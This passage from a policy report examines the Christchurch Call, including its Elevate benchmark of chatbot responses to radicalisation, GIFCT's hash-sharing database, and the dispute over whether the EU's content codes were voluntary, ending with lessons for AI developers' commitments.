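By May 2024, 56 governments and 19 companies supported the Call. That month Macron and New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced that a charity would take over the secretariat's work. Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* gives 30 June as the end date for New Zealand's public funding. The Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* dates the charity's registration to 27 May. Ardern, who had been the government's unpaid envoy to the Call, became its patron.

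Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the change, under which the foundation would rely on charities and on companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Wolbers argued that companies take an initiative more seriously when they pay for it, and that requiring payment would help to separate companies that wanted reform from those that wanted publicity. Wolbers conceded that the sums may be trivial for such large companies. Wolbers had previously worked for Meta's Oversight Board, which depends on Meta's money. Meta had given the board more than $280 million and followed 71 per cent of its recommendations.

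The opposite risk is at least as serious. TRUSTe had little reason to be strict with the websites that paid for its privacy seal, and a foundation that needs Meta's support has a similar reason not to publish a harsh assessment of Meta. The foundation's budget is also small enough that losing one large donor would hurt. GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* puts its revenue at NZ$3.7 million in the 2025 financial year. Philanthropic money, such as a two-year grant listed in Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2026), may give it some independence.

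### Testing chatbots

In November 2026 the foundation released Elevate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to people who may be moving towards political violence. Other tests mostly examine whether a model will help someone plan an attack or write propaganda. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes Elevate's method. Researchers first write messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on public material about extremism, and experts check that they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, because safeguards can break down after many exchanges. Judges score the conversation against set criteria.

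The foundation tested 11 chatbots. In some conversations the simulated user asks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing the user towards a more extreme position. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that a chatbot failed a conversation if most of the judges decided it had. The foundation did not require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about when harmless venting becomes dangerous.

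The benchmark avoids the main weakness of the 2022 evaluation, in which the advisory network depended partly on supporters' survey answers. A tester can question a public chatbot whether or not its developer cooperates. But a good score would not show that joining the Call had changed anything, and a simulated user cannot show how a real person would react. Platforms also helped shape the criteria in workshops with governments, researchers and civil society.

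The benchmark does not cover what a company does when its own staff notice a dangerous user. Windeler and Rice cite a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT for planning, and OpenAI had not contacted local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. OpenAI had belonged to the Call for more than two years. The Call's supporters promise "appropriate cooperation" with law enforcement over terrorist and violent extremist content, but the wording is too vague to determine whether OpenAI broke that promise, or whether the promise applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

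### Would companies have acted anyway?

Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, thinks companies would probably have developed most of the relevant tools without the Call. The Call promoted a tool built by Google to smaller platforms. It also promoted a transparency website launched by a firm that did not appear among its members. Howell adds that a video of a protester's self-immolation in Washington was still easy to find in 2024. This example is weaker because the video, though shocking, did not show a terrorist attack.

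The order of events in 2019 partly supports Howell. In March, Facebook decided to ban white nationalist content, and it announced its livestreaming rule just before the summit. The attack had damaged Facebook's reputation badly enough to give it reason to act, although the approaching summit may have influenced the livestreaming rule. Twitter and YouTube also joined the Call but did not adopt Facebook's ban, so membership did not produce a common policy.

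Luxon said the Call had "curtailed violent extremism online", but the joint statement gave no figures for this. Supporters' claim about crisis protocols is more credible. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says in GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call* that the industry's incident protocol was a major development that came out of the Call. Although companies could have written a protocol among themselves, they could not have made dozens of governments agree on whom to contact during an attack. The Call therefore probably made more difference to coordination than to how each platform moderates content.

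### Laws on terrorist content

On 4 April 2019, less than three weeks after the attack and before the Call existed, Australia's parliament made it a crime for companies to leave "abhorrent violent material" online once they knew about it. A company that does not remove such material quickly can be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

The EU's law also began before the Call, with a European Commission proposal in September 2018, six months before the attack. The European Parliament first voted on it in April 2019. Since June 2022, platforms have had to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority, and those that persistently fail to do so can be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Call may have increased political support for the law, but the terrorist attacks in France and Austria in late 2020, shortly before negotiators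 reached agreement, more likely explain its final progress.

New Zealand's own law is the most plausible example of the Call's influence. In 2019 the country's censors took three days to ban the livestream. A 2021 amendment lets the chief censor make temporary decisions much faster, makes livestreaming illegal material an offence, and allows officials to order such material removed. Companies that refuse face penalties of up to NZ$200,000. The amendment fits the Call's promise to "consider" regulation, but New Zealand had just seen how slow its procedures were and would probably have changed them without an international pledge.

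The Call's influence is easier to trace in another voluntary arrangement, the EU's crisis protocol of October 2019, which Bromell describes as part of the EU's response to the Call. By 2023 New Zealand officials hoped the Digital Services Act would strengthen their own work, if European regulators accepted the Call's protocols as a way for platforms to reduce the risks the law covers.

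## Incident records and internal documents: the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) publishes how many hashes its members have shared after each attack, so it has a fuller public record than the Christchurch Call. But GIFCT compiles that record itself, and most of it measures activity rather than results. Some of the disputes inside the organisation became public only in 2024, when WIRED reported on internal documents.

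### From four companies to a separate organisation

In December 2015, when Islamic State was recruiting on the large social networks, the European Commission brought technology companies and interior ministers together in the EU Internet Forum. A year later Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos. On 13 June 2017 the British and French leaders, Theresa May and Emmanuel Macron, said they would explore making companies legally liable for failing to remove such content. Thirteen days later the four companies announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), according to its *About* page.

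The companies had started sharing hashes before May and Macron made their threat, so the threat can't explain the whole project. But the earlier work had also followed a year of official pressure. If the companies hoped to avoid a law, they failed, because the Commission proposed one on terrorist content in 2018.

After the Christchurch attack, the forum's founding companies concluded that the industry had to cooperate more. In September 2019, at an event led by Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron alongside the UN General Assembly, they announced that the forum would become a non-profit with its own technology, programming and operations teams. Governments and civil society groups got seats on an advisory committee, while the founding companies kept control of the board and continued to provide the budget.

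### From upload to decision

The database uses two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a different hash. A perceptual hash can also find near-copies, such as cropped or slightly blurred images, because similar images get similar hashes. According to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022), a company makes a perceptual hash by converting an image to black and white, shrinking it to a standard size and using a mathematical procedure to turn the result into a hash.

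When a moderator at one company finds a recruitment video that fits GIFCT's inclusion rules, the company can add the video's hash to the database, with labels for the type of content and the group behind it. If someone uploads a copy to a second platform, that platform computes the copy's hash and finds the match. The second company then decides what to do under its own rules. GIFCT's diagram of the process includes a human reviewer at the second company, but GIFCT says it does not dictate how members use the hashes, so a company could presumably remove matches automatically.

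According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing about 408,000 distinct items, at the end of 2025. The rules at first covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019, GIFCT added footage by attackers, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda.

About 70 per cent of all hashes now carry the label for content that glorifies terrorist acts. This is probably the hardest category to apply consistently, because the same clip can appear in propaganda, a news report or a human rights archive.

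The report does not include the number of uploads that matched a hash, or how many of those the members removed. When the database held only 200,000 hashes, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, similarly objected in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that GIFCT gave no concrete details of how the hashes had reduced terrorist content online.

### Halle, Buffalo and later attacks

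In October 2019 a gunman used Twitch to livestream his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Twitch said about five people watched live and 2,200 more saw the recording in the 30 minutes before the company removed it. GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol for the first time. It had created the protocol after the Christchurch attacks as a procedure for alerting members and sharing hashes of an attacker's footage.

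Removing a livestream quickly may do little to limit how many people see the footage. In May 2022, a white supremacist streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, where he killed ten people. Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes of the first shots. The Washington Post reported that only 22 people had seen it live, but that a copy on another site, Streamable, drew more than 3 million views.

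The shooting began at about 2.30 p.m., and GIFCT's account of the case, *Incident Response* (2022), puts the activation at 4.52 p.m., more than two hours later. Members had already noticed the attack and were exchanging information by then, but GIFCT opened the database to hashes of the footage only after the activation. Members added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos before GIFCT ended the activation the next evening. GIFCT acknowledged that these counts did not measure how far the footage had spread.

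It also acknowledged that members could not yet share hashes of manifestos or of web addresses where terrorist content was stored, though it had announced the year before that they would be able to. Hashed addresses could have helped members recognise links to the copy on Streamable, which did not join GIFCT until 2024.

The table gives the number of hashes for each attack at the end of 2025.

| Attack | Year | Event | Hashes |
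|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | 2022 | Killing of a man | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 2019 | Shootings at two mosques | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US | 2022 | Shooting at a supermarket | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | 2019 | Attack on a synagogue | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | 2025 | Stabbing | 6,652 |
| Memphis, US | 2022 | Series of shootings | 3,703 |
| Eskişehir, Turkey | 2024 | Stabbings | 1,378 |
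| Volgograd, Russia | 2024 | Killing and hostage-taking | 840 |
| Levittown, US | 2024 | Killing at a home | 757 |
| Glendale, US | 2020 | Shooting at an entertainment district | 572 |
| Pirkkala, Finland | 2025 | Stabbings | 99 |
| Perry, US | 2024 | Shooting at a high school | 41 |
| Louisville, US | 2023 | Shooting at a bank | 3 |

Four attacks account for 95 per cent of these hashes. The differences between attacks are weak evidence of how well the companies responded. A high count may mean that supporters made many edited versions, that members searched hard for them, or that the footage has been circulating for years. Members were still adding hashes of the Buffalo footage in 2023, according to GIFCT (2024). The three hashes for Louisville could mean that the platform removed the video before many people copied it, or that members made little effort to record the copies. Even two stabbings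 in the same year are hard to compare. Members added 6,652 hashes for Odintsovo in the last 16 days of 2025, and 99 for Pirkkala in more than seven months.

Halle and Buffalo can't be compared on how quickly GIFCT alerted its members either, because its list of activations gives dates but not times. A more useful record would include, for each attack, when the footage first appeared, when members received the alert, and what share of attempted uploads each platform blocked. Attacks would still differ in audience and language, but readers could see whether the companies were responding faster over time.

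### Fourteen activations in 2025

In 2025, GIFCT shared information about 113 violent incidents and activated its response framework 14 times. It opened its database to an attacker's footage in only two of those activations, after attacks in Pirkkala and Odintsovo. It used the others mainly to coordinate information, for instance after the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans.

In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its old categories with three new ones. A "Perpetrator Content Incident" involves footage by the attacker, a "Digital Footprint Incident" involves an attacker who left a substantial online trail but no footage, and an "Incident Advisory" covers unclear or continuing events. GIFCT (2025) said the new framework had a broader scope, so a rise in activations would not necessarily mean a rise in attacks. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* page lists 21 more activations between January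 and 2 October 2026. Seven of these involved attackers' footage, more than in any earlier full year. The broader scope explains this increase less well, because the old framework already covered such footage.

GIFCT's counts do not always agree. Its annual reports give two activations for 2023 and seven for 2024, while the current list shows three and five. In the 2024 report, the board's chair mentions four, which may include only the cases with attackers' footage. Anyone can check numbers this small against the list, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a count of 2.4 million hashes.

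### What WIRED found

A WIRED investigation in September 2024 reported that GIFCT had turned down TikTok's application to join, that a harmless song had entered the database, and that no outsider had audited the database. Some members had not paid the contributions GIFCT asked for, and X had left the board. Readers could not inspect the internal documents, but GIFCT's own publications support several of these findings.

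GIFCT's annual report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) lists only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members, so X had indeed left the board. The report lists no board member from the wider membership, although GIFCT's website had described a board that included at least one.

GIFCT's funding arrangement allowed free riding. From the end of 2021, it suggested contributions based on a company's revenue, but a member that paid nothing could still use the database. In 2023 it received $3.7 million and spent $4.2 million, covering the difference from the founders' earlier investments.

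One harmless song in the database shows that lawful material could get past the inclusion rules, and a mistake in a shared database can affect every platform that uses it. But a single example isn't enough to estimate the error rate among more than 2 million hashes. An auditor could estimate it by drawing 1,000 hashes at random and looking at the original content. If ten were wrong, the estimate for the whole database would be about 24,000 wrong hashes.

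That audit would be difficult, because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash and members delete the originals when their retention periods end. The design protects users' privacy but prevents outsiders from seeing what the companies have listed. Members can comment on one another's hashes, but only about 2 per cent of hashes have comments, most of which agree with the original decision. Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* in 2024. It examined the inclusion rules and recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy, but it does not appear to have tested a random sample of hashes against the originals.

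### The human rights assessment

GIFCT had received a warning about wrongful removals three years before WIRED's report. It had commissioned BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to study its effects on human rights. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) drew on contributions from about 40 people and organisations outside the member companies. GIFCT paid for the work, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment concentrated on future risks and did not examine how individual companies had used the database.

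One of the assessment's main concerns was that companies using shared hashes would remove too much content. It also found that the counterterrorism field focused disproportionately on Islamist content, and warned that some governments might use GIFCT to press companies into restricting speech. GIFCT does not seem to have published how many of the assessment's 47 recommendations it has carried out, and its report for 2025 still lists implementing them as work for the year ahead. Its record on some of the main recommendations is mixed.

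| Recommendation | Later record |
|---|---|
| Adopt a human rights policy | Done |
| Define terrorist content by behaviour rather than by group | Largely done; 92% of hashes have a behavioural label |
| Recruit more companies from outside the US | Partly done; at least four of the seven that joined in 2025 were American |
| Strengthen controls and oversight of the database | Partly done; members can comment on hashes and remove their own |
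| Review within two years whether people from outside the companies should share decisions | Only companies sit on the board |

Allison-Hope and colleagues called a board of four founding companies unsustainable in the medium to long term. The first elected members, Discord and Twitch, took their seats in 2026. Smaller platforms are now represented on the board, but people whose posts the companies remove still have no vote.

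BSR later trained GIFCT's members and reviewed applicants' human rights policies. BSR knows the organisation well, but this continuing work makes it a less independent judge of whether GIFCT followed its advice.

### New members and compulsory fees

TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025 after all, along with Anthropic, Snap, Roblox, GitHub, SoundCloud and 4D Hype. Membership reached 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026), which also announced another elected board seat and a redesign of the advisory body. X, which had already left the EU's disinformation code and been removed from Australia's, gave up its GIFCT membership in 2025 to concentrate on its internal safety work. Only members can use the database, so X lost access to the other companies' hashes, and they can no longer receive new ones from X.

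GIFCT's membership has grown, but not all members share hashes. GIFCT's report for 2025 lists 23 services and companies that were connected to the hash database or in the process of connecting, and neither TikTok nor Anthropic is among them. Anthropic may have more use for research on how extremists exploit chatbots than for hashes of old videos.

GIFCT also made fees compulsory in 2025. Its income that year was $3.76 million, about 1 per cent more than in 2023, so the change had not yet raised much extra money. It spent about $216,000 on incident response and the database together, less than on academic research or events. Members pay for their own engineers and moderators, so the full cost of the system is higher.

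Unlike most of the other pledges, GIFCT requires companies to meet conditions before they join. Applicants must ban terrorist activity, let users appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. While working with GIFCT in 2025, three platforms published their first transparency report and six made their first public commitment on human rights. These changes are modest, and a report need only give general figures on removals, but joining clearly required companies to do something new.

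### A content cartel?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls arrangements like this "content cartels", by analogy with competitors who agree on prices. The worry is that a few large companies jointly decide what people may post, in a system that users can't inspect, and that smaller platforms then adopt those decisions. If one platform wrongly removes a video, its owner can post it elsewhere, but a wrong hash may lead several platforms to remove it, and the owner may never learn that they all relied on the same entry.

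Members are free to make their own decisions, which weakens the comparison with a cartel. The Counter Extremism Project found it disturbing that members need not agree on content rules. But this freedom is an important safeguard for free expression, provided that companies review the matches, which small companies with few moderators are the least likely to do.

The admission process fits the cartel argument better. GIFCT, its members and its board confirm each new member. When TikTok failed to get in, the board included Meta and YouTube, two of TikTok's largest competitors, so they had a say in whether TikTok could use a safety tool. They may have had good reasons to keep TikTok out, such as concern about sharing sensitive information with a Chinese-owned company.

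Smaller firms need shared tools. People who lose an account on a large network can move to a site with hardly any staff, which could not assemble hundreds of thousands of examples itself. JustPaste.it, a small site for sharing text and images, connected to the database with technical help from Facebook. The Buffalo video spread through Streamable, a smaller host outside the system. Allison-Hope and colleagues add that a common definition could help companies without large policy teams and help them resist governments that define terrorism too broadly.

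The benefits are clearest for footage of known attacks, because companies can quickly agree on what it shows, but only about 13 per cent of the hashes are labelled as showing such an attack. The cartel argument is strongest for the much larger collection of material labelled as glorification, because those decisions need more judgement and nobody outside the companies can check them. Splitting up the database would deprive small platforms of help without correcting any wrong entries. An independent audit and a right for users to challenge a hash would address the problem more directly.

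## Subpoenaed documents: were the EU codes voluntary?

Thousands of pages of emails and meeting notes about the EU's hate speech and disinformation codes are public, unlike the internal documents behind WIRED's account of GIFCT. The Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee obtained them mostly by subpoena and published them to support its argument that the codes were never voluntary. The documents show that the European Commission steadily pressed companies, but they give much less support to the claim that companies had to obey. The majority also misdescribes some of the exhibits it relies on most.

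### What the committee obtained

In February 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, sent subpoenas to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. Reddit received one in April and OpenAI in November. Stanford University and two civil society groups, Access Now and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, supplied documents on request.

The first report, in July 2025, dealt mainly with the Digital Services Act (DSA). The House Judiciary Committee (2025) argued in it that platforms can "mitigate" the risk of disinformation only by censoring users. The second report, in February 2026, also covered the codes. By then the committee had received tens of thousands of pages of documents, and it published 302 exhibits totaling more than 2,700 pages.

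The House Judiciary Committee counts at least 94 meetings of the disinformation code's signatories between 2022 and 2024, including 30 on crises such as the war in Ukraine and 18 on fact-checking. Including meetings for the hate speech code and the EU Internet Forum, the total is more than 100. For most of these meetings, the evidence is an invitation or an agenda. A typical agenda listed "policy changes" related to disinformation for platforms to report, but it doesn't show whether an official threatened anyone or whether a company changed a rule afterwards. The committee's report describes the meetings as an "opportunity" for pressure. Its press release, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), goes further and says the Commission "repeatedly pressured" platforms in more than 100 meetings.

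### The exhibits behind the main claims

The most quoted document is a Google email thread from June 2023, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Internal Platform Exhibits* (2026). The committee also relies heavily on two documents in its *Disinformation Code Exhibits* (2026): an email to platforms from the office of Commission vice-president Věra Jourová, and notes of a meeting between Jourová and TikTok's interim chief executive.

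| Document | The committee's account | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Google emails, June 2023 | Companies knew they had no real choice about joining "these voluntary initiatives" | One employee's aside about joining a single subgroup on generative AI |
| TikTok meeting, April 2021 | Officials said the codes would fill a "regulatory gap" until a law passed | Jourová said the DSA would fill the gap that the disinformation code left |
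| TikTok meeting, April 2021 | An official explained companies' obligations by saying "content moderation is important" | The official granted that it was important but wanted more focus on algorithms |
| Email to platforms, October 2020 | With the Commission president's approval, staff asked how companies planned to update their rules before the vaccine rollout | An official asked for "any relevant updates" on rules, with the president's "knowledge" |

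The Google thread began when the Commission asked signatories whether they wanted to join the new subgroup and perhaps co-chair it. An employee assumed that Google would join, adding in brackets "we don't really have a choice". Colleagues were keen. One noted that Microsoft "didn't waste one second", and another wanted to co-chair "to best align our interests". The committee blacked out the names, so readers can't tell how senior the employees were. Brussels Signal's *EC interfered in elections across Europe and censors content, US Republicans say* (2026) described the bracketed remark as an admission by "platform executives" that they had no real choice but to comply.

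A later message in the same thread is better evidence for the committee. A colleague explained that the co-chairs set the agenda under "(strong) impetus" from the Commission, which could put heavy pressure on a "consensus" it disliked. Formally, one platform can block a change to the code's reporting rules, but the email suggests this veto would be harder to use in practice.

The TikTok notes also support the committee's broader point, because an official called the disinformation code "a bridge to legislation", almost the same phrase the White House used for its AI commitments. However, the official expected the code to remain important after the law passed.

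Other exhibits show TikTok declining a request for data. In March 2021 it told the Commission that it could provide "very little more" than the COVID-19 figures it already supplied. An official answered that several of the indicators might not be relevant to TikTok and offered a call. This was one company, and refusing to supply data is easier than refusing to remove a post, but the exchange is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which companies had to comply.

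### Stronger evidence of pressure

Some of the best evidence for the committee's case was already public. In December 2016 Jourová said that companies would "have to act quickly" to convince her that a non-legislative approach could work. In June 2022 the Commission tweeted that the DSA would back up the disinformation code, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover for companies that did not comply. The tweet overstated the law, since breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the Commission is the body that would impose any fines.

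The private documents show that in October 2021 the Commission sent signatories comments on their draft of the new disinformation code, to align it with "the Commission's expectations". It expected them to sign every commitment relevant to their services. According to the committee, the Commission also deleted a sentence about the "voluntary nature" of the hate speech code from a 2023 draft. In 2024 a senior official, Renate Nikolay, told signatories of the disinformation code that refusing to join could count against a platform. Under the DSA, refusing without explanation could already count against one.

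In the most direct case, according to the committee, Commission officials asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok in December 2022 to check an American documentary about vaccines and respond in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film. Under the 2018 code, companies were not to remove lawful content solely because they thought it false. The film may have broken YouTube's own rules against vaccine misinformation, but officials had drawn the company's attention to it.

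The committee's claim that the codes were "effectively mandatory" fits less well with what companies did later. Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, and the remaining large platforms dropped nearly a third of their commitments before the code gained legal recognition. The Commission has not fined any company for leaving the code or dropping commitments. TikTok rewrote its worldwide rules in 2024, but the document the committee quotes attributes the changes mainly to the DSA, which is binding.

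### What a partisan selection can prove

The documents appear to be genuine, and the emails are good evidence of what people wrote. But the committee had an argument to make and chose which exhibits to publish, so the published exhibits cannot show how often companies felt forced to act or how many other requests they refused.

The emails are probably more reliable than what companies have said since. The people who wrote them were explaining a decision to colleagues and had little reason to expect publication. By contrast, Alphabet wrote to the committee in September 2025 about pressure from the Biden administration and threats from foreign regulators, as Caldwell (2025) reported in *‘UNACCEPTABLE’: Google Blasts Biden Admin Speech Policies*. Alphabet was under subpoena and Republicans controlled the government, so it had good reason to present its past cooperation as reluctant.

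### The replies

In January 2025, before either report, the Commission denied censoring social media. It had told Jordan in 2024 that the DSA applied only in the EU. *Guidance to strengthen the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2021) described the disinformation code as self-regulatory, although the Commission was then telling signatories how to rewrite it.

The committee's Democrats answered the July report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Republicans had written that a Commission workshop treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The Democrats explained that the phrase came from a hypothetical case in which someone posted a picture of a woman in a hijab labelled a terrorist and repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl. They also pointed out that platforms had left up most of the posts that the July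 report said governments had flagged.

Their statistical argument is weaker. They quote the Commission's figure that platforms make more than 99 per cent of moderation decisions under their own terms, while orders from authorities account for less than 0.001 per cent of removals. But if officials had persuaded a platform to tighten its terms, every removal under the new terms would still count as the platform's own decision.

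Democrats and Republicans also disagree about whether European rules must affect Americans. Democrats say companies can apply separate rules in Europe. Republicans answer that this would be expensive, require location data and be easy to evade. Platforms can do this for individual posts, since testers under the hate speech code found that X often hid a post in only one country. Separate policies for whole subjects would be harder to run.

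In *The US GOP’s disinformation on Europe’s Digital Rules* (2025), a commentary for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Chris Kremidas-Courtney defends the DSA because it went through public consultation and parliamentary negotiation and is subject to review by the EU's court. This is a good defence of the law but not of the codes, which no parliament voted on. And when a company removes a post under its own terms, the user has no official order to challenge.

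DiResta and Jackson (2025), in *Regulation or Repression?*, come closest to answering whether the codes were voluntary. They point out that Meta and other companies helped write the disinformation code and that Meta boasted of its "deep involvement". They accept, as Griffin did, that opting out becomes harder in practice once the code is part of the DSA. They wrote before both reports, so they could not address the private emails. Neither the Democrats nor Kremidas-Courtney discussed the codes.

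### Censorship creep

Civil liberties groups had raised the underlying objection years before Republicans did. Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, left the Commission's talks with platforms on the day the hate speech code appeared in May 2016, partly because companies would judge legality under their own terms.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron developed the argument in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018). Companies changed their terms of service and agreed to share hashes of extremist material in response to European officials' threats of legislation. Terms of service usually apply worldwide, and a company can enforce them without a judge, whereas a court order normally applies in one country and concerns particular material that a judge has found illegal. Citron's "censorship creep" is the tendency of such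 arrangements to spread from terrorist propaganda to other speech, including political dissent, because their definitions are vague.

Citron recommended clear definitions, a way for users to appeal, detailed reports on what governments had asked for, and ombudsmen to review those requests, but did not conclude that companies should stop cooperating with governments. If the Commission and the companies had published each request and its result, the public could have learned about the vaccine film without a subpoena.

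### The American test for coercion

American courts have long had to decide when official persuasion becomes coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not ban books, but distributors withdrew the listed ones.

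The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not do anything that, in context, people would reasonably understand as a threat of government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company perceived a threat.

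A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* showed how difficult it can be to get courts to apply that test. Two states and five social media users sued, saying the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts, many about COVID-19. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official's pressure probably caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, and that platforms had begun restricting similar posts before many of the contacts. The dissenters thought that one user had shown this link and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

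These rulings do not bind the Commission, which must respect freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but they help in judging the exhibits. A list of meetings would not be enough under *Murthy*. The vaccine film comes closer, because the committee identifies the request, the platform and the removal.

*Vullo* draws attention to the official's power, and the Commission's power grew over time. In 2016 the Commission could threaten only to propose a law, which the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve. Since 2023 it has been able to investigate and fine the same companies it invites to join codes. The codes were therefore more voluntary in their early years than they are now.

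### Can a pledge be both effective and voluntary?

In the bargaining model, a company has little reason to make a demanding pledge without a credible threat of legislation. But the more certain the law becomes, the more signing resembles complying early. Complete freedom from pressure is therefore the wrong test of whether a government-brokered pledge is voluntary, because few demanding pledges would pass it.

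A better standard is whether the government could lawfully require what it is asking for. The hate speech code meets this standard fairly easily, since it concerns speech that EU countries already prohibit, although companies may remove lawful posts by mistake. Much of the disinformation code meets it too, because EU law now covers political advertising and researchers' access to data. The objection is strongest where officials press platforms to remove or hide lawful posts, because courts might strike down a law ordering the same thing.

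### Political consequences

The dispute had led to sanctions before the second report. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials it accused of censoring Americans. That December it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing, *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2026), the day after publishing its February report. In March it wrote to TikTok about preserving records and alleged an attempt to hide censorship efforts from the public (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). It has since published a report on Brazil. In its *Statement of Solidarity* (2026), the EDRi network called the committee's portrayal of civil society groups as "censorious" an "unprecedented attack" and urged the EU to keep enforcing its laws.

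The Commission has kept both codes, and X, whose cause the committee champions, still belongs to the hate speech code. But before American companies sign a European pledge, they now have to consider that Congress may demand their emails about it and treat their cooperation as censorship.

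## What the precedents predict for AI commitments

The table reduces each of the eight arrangements to a few phrases, so that the AI commitments can be set against them.

| Arrangement | Threat of a law | Promise | Checking | Cost of leaving | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online privacy | Real until 2001, then weak | Mostly vague | Surveys by regulator and academics | None, unless a company deceived customers | Children's privacy law; later state laws |
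| EU hate speech code | Strong | Numerical deadline | Outside testers | Low | DSA code; some duties in the DSA |
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism | Strong at the start | Share hashes, without targets | Its own reports | Loss of shared hashes | None directly |
| EU Product Safety Pledge | Moderate | Numerical deadlines | Pooled company figures | Very low | Deadline now in EU law |
| EU disinformation code | Moderate, then strong | Vague, later detailed | Outsiders assessing company reports | Closer attention from regulators | DSA code; political advertising law |
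| Christchurch Call | Moderate | Vague | Evaluation mostly withheld | Bad publicity | Little visible |
| Australia's disinformation code | Strong, then weak | Vague, mostly optional | Regulator without powers | Almost none | Bill withdrawn |
| Secure by Design | Weak | Specific goals, no targets | Companies' own statements | None | None |

Companies kept their promises most reliably when those promises contained a number. Platforms reviewed a majority of hate speech notices within 24 hours in every official round after the first, and marketplaces usually met their two-day deadline. Companies tended to make less effort when a law became less likely, as in American online advertising after 2001. They seldom withdrew from a pledge, but they often dropped individual promises or stopped doing the work. When legislators borrowed from a pledge, they mostly took deadlines, labels and reports, and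 left out any target for reducing the harm.

All of these patterns have exceptions. The advertisers' promise to honour Do Not Track came with a nine-month timetable and collapsed anyway. Platforms cut their commitments under the EU disinformation code in 2025, just as it was gaining legal force, and about 100 companies signed Secure by Design after the threat behind it had faded. Twitter left the EU code openly. The American children's privacy law limits conduct rather than just requiring a report, because websites must get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data.

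The patterns deserve only modest confidence. Microsoft took part in at least six of the eight arrangements and the European Commission brokered three, so the cases are not all independent. All eight also left a public record, so the sample misses any pledges that were quietly forgotten. Cause and effect may be reversed, because a company will more readily agree to a number it already expects to meet, as Google apparently did in 2016. It is also easy to find patterns in eight cases after seeing how they turned out. The AI commitments provide a somewhat fairer test, although several of the companies are the same.

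### Did AI developers keep their more specific promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done the work, so a zero can mean either that it didn't do the work or that it didn't publish evidence of it.

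OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3. The average was 53 per cent. The results for specific promises are mixed, though these should have scored best if they are easier to enforce.

| Promise | Wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Establish or join a forum for sharing information | Specific | 100% |
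| Report what models can do | Fairly specific | 100% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Fairly specific | 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Specific | 34% |
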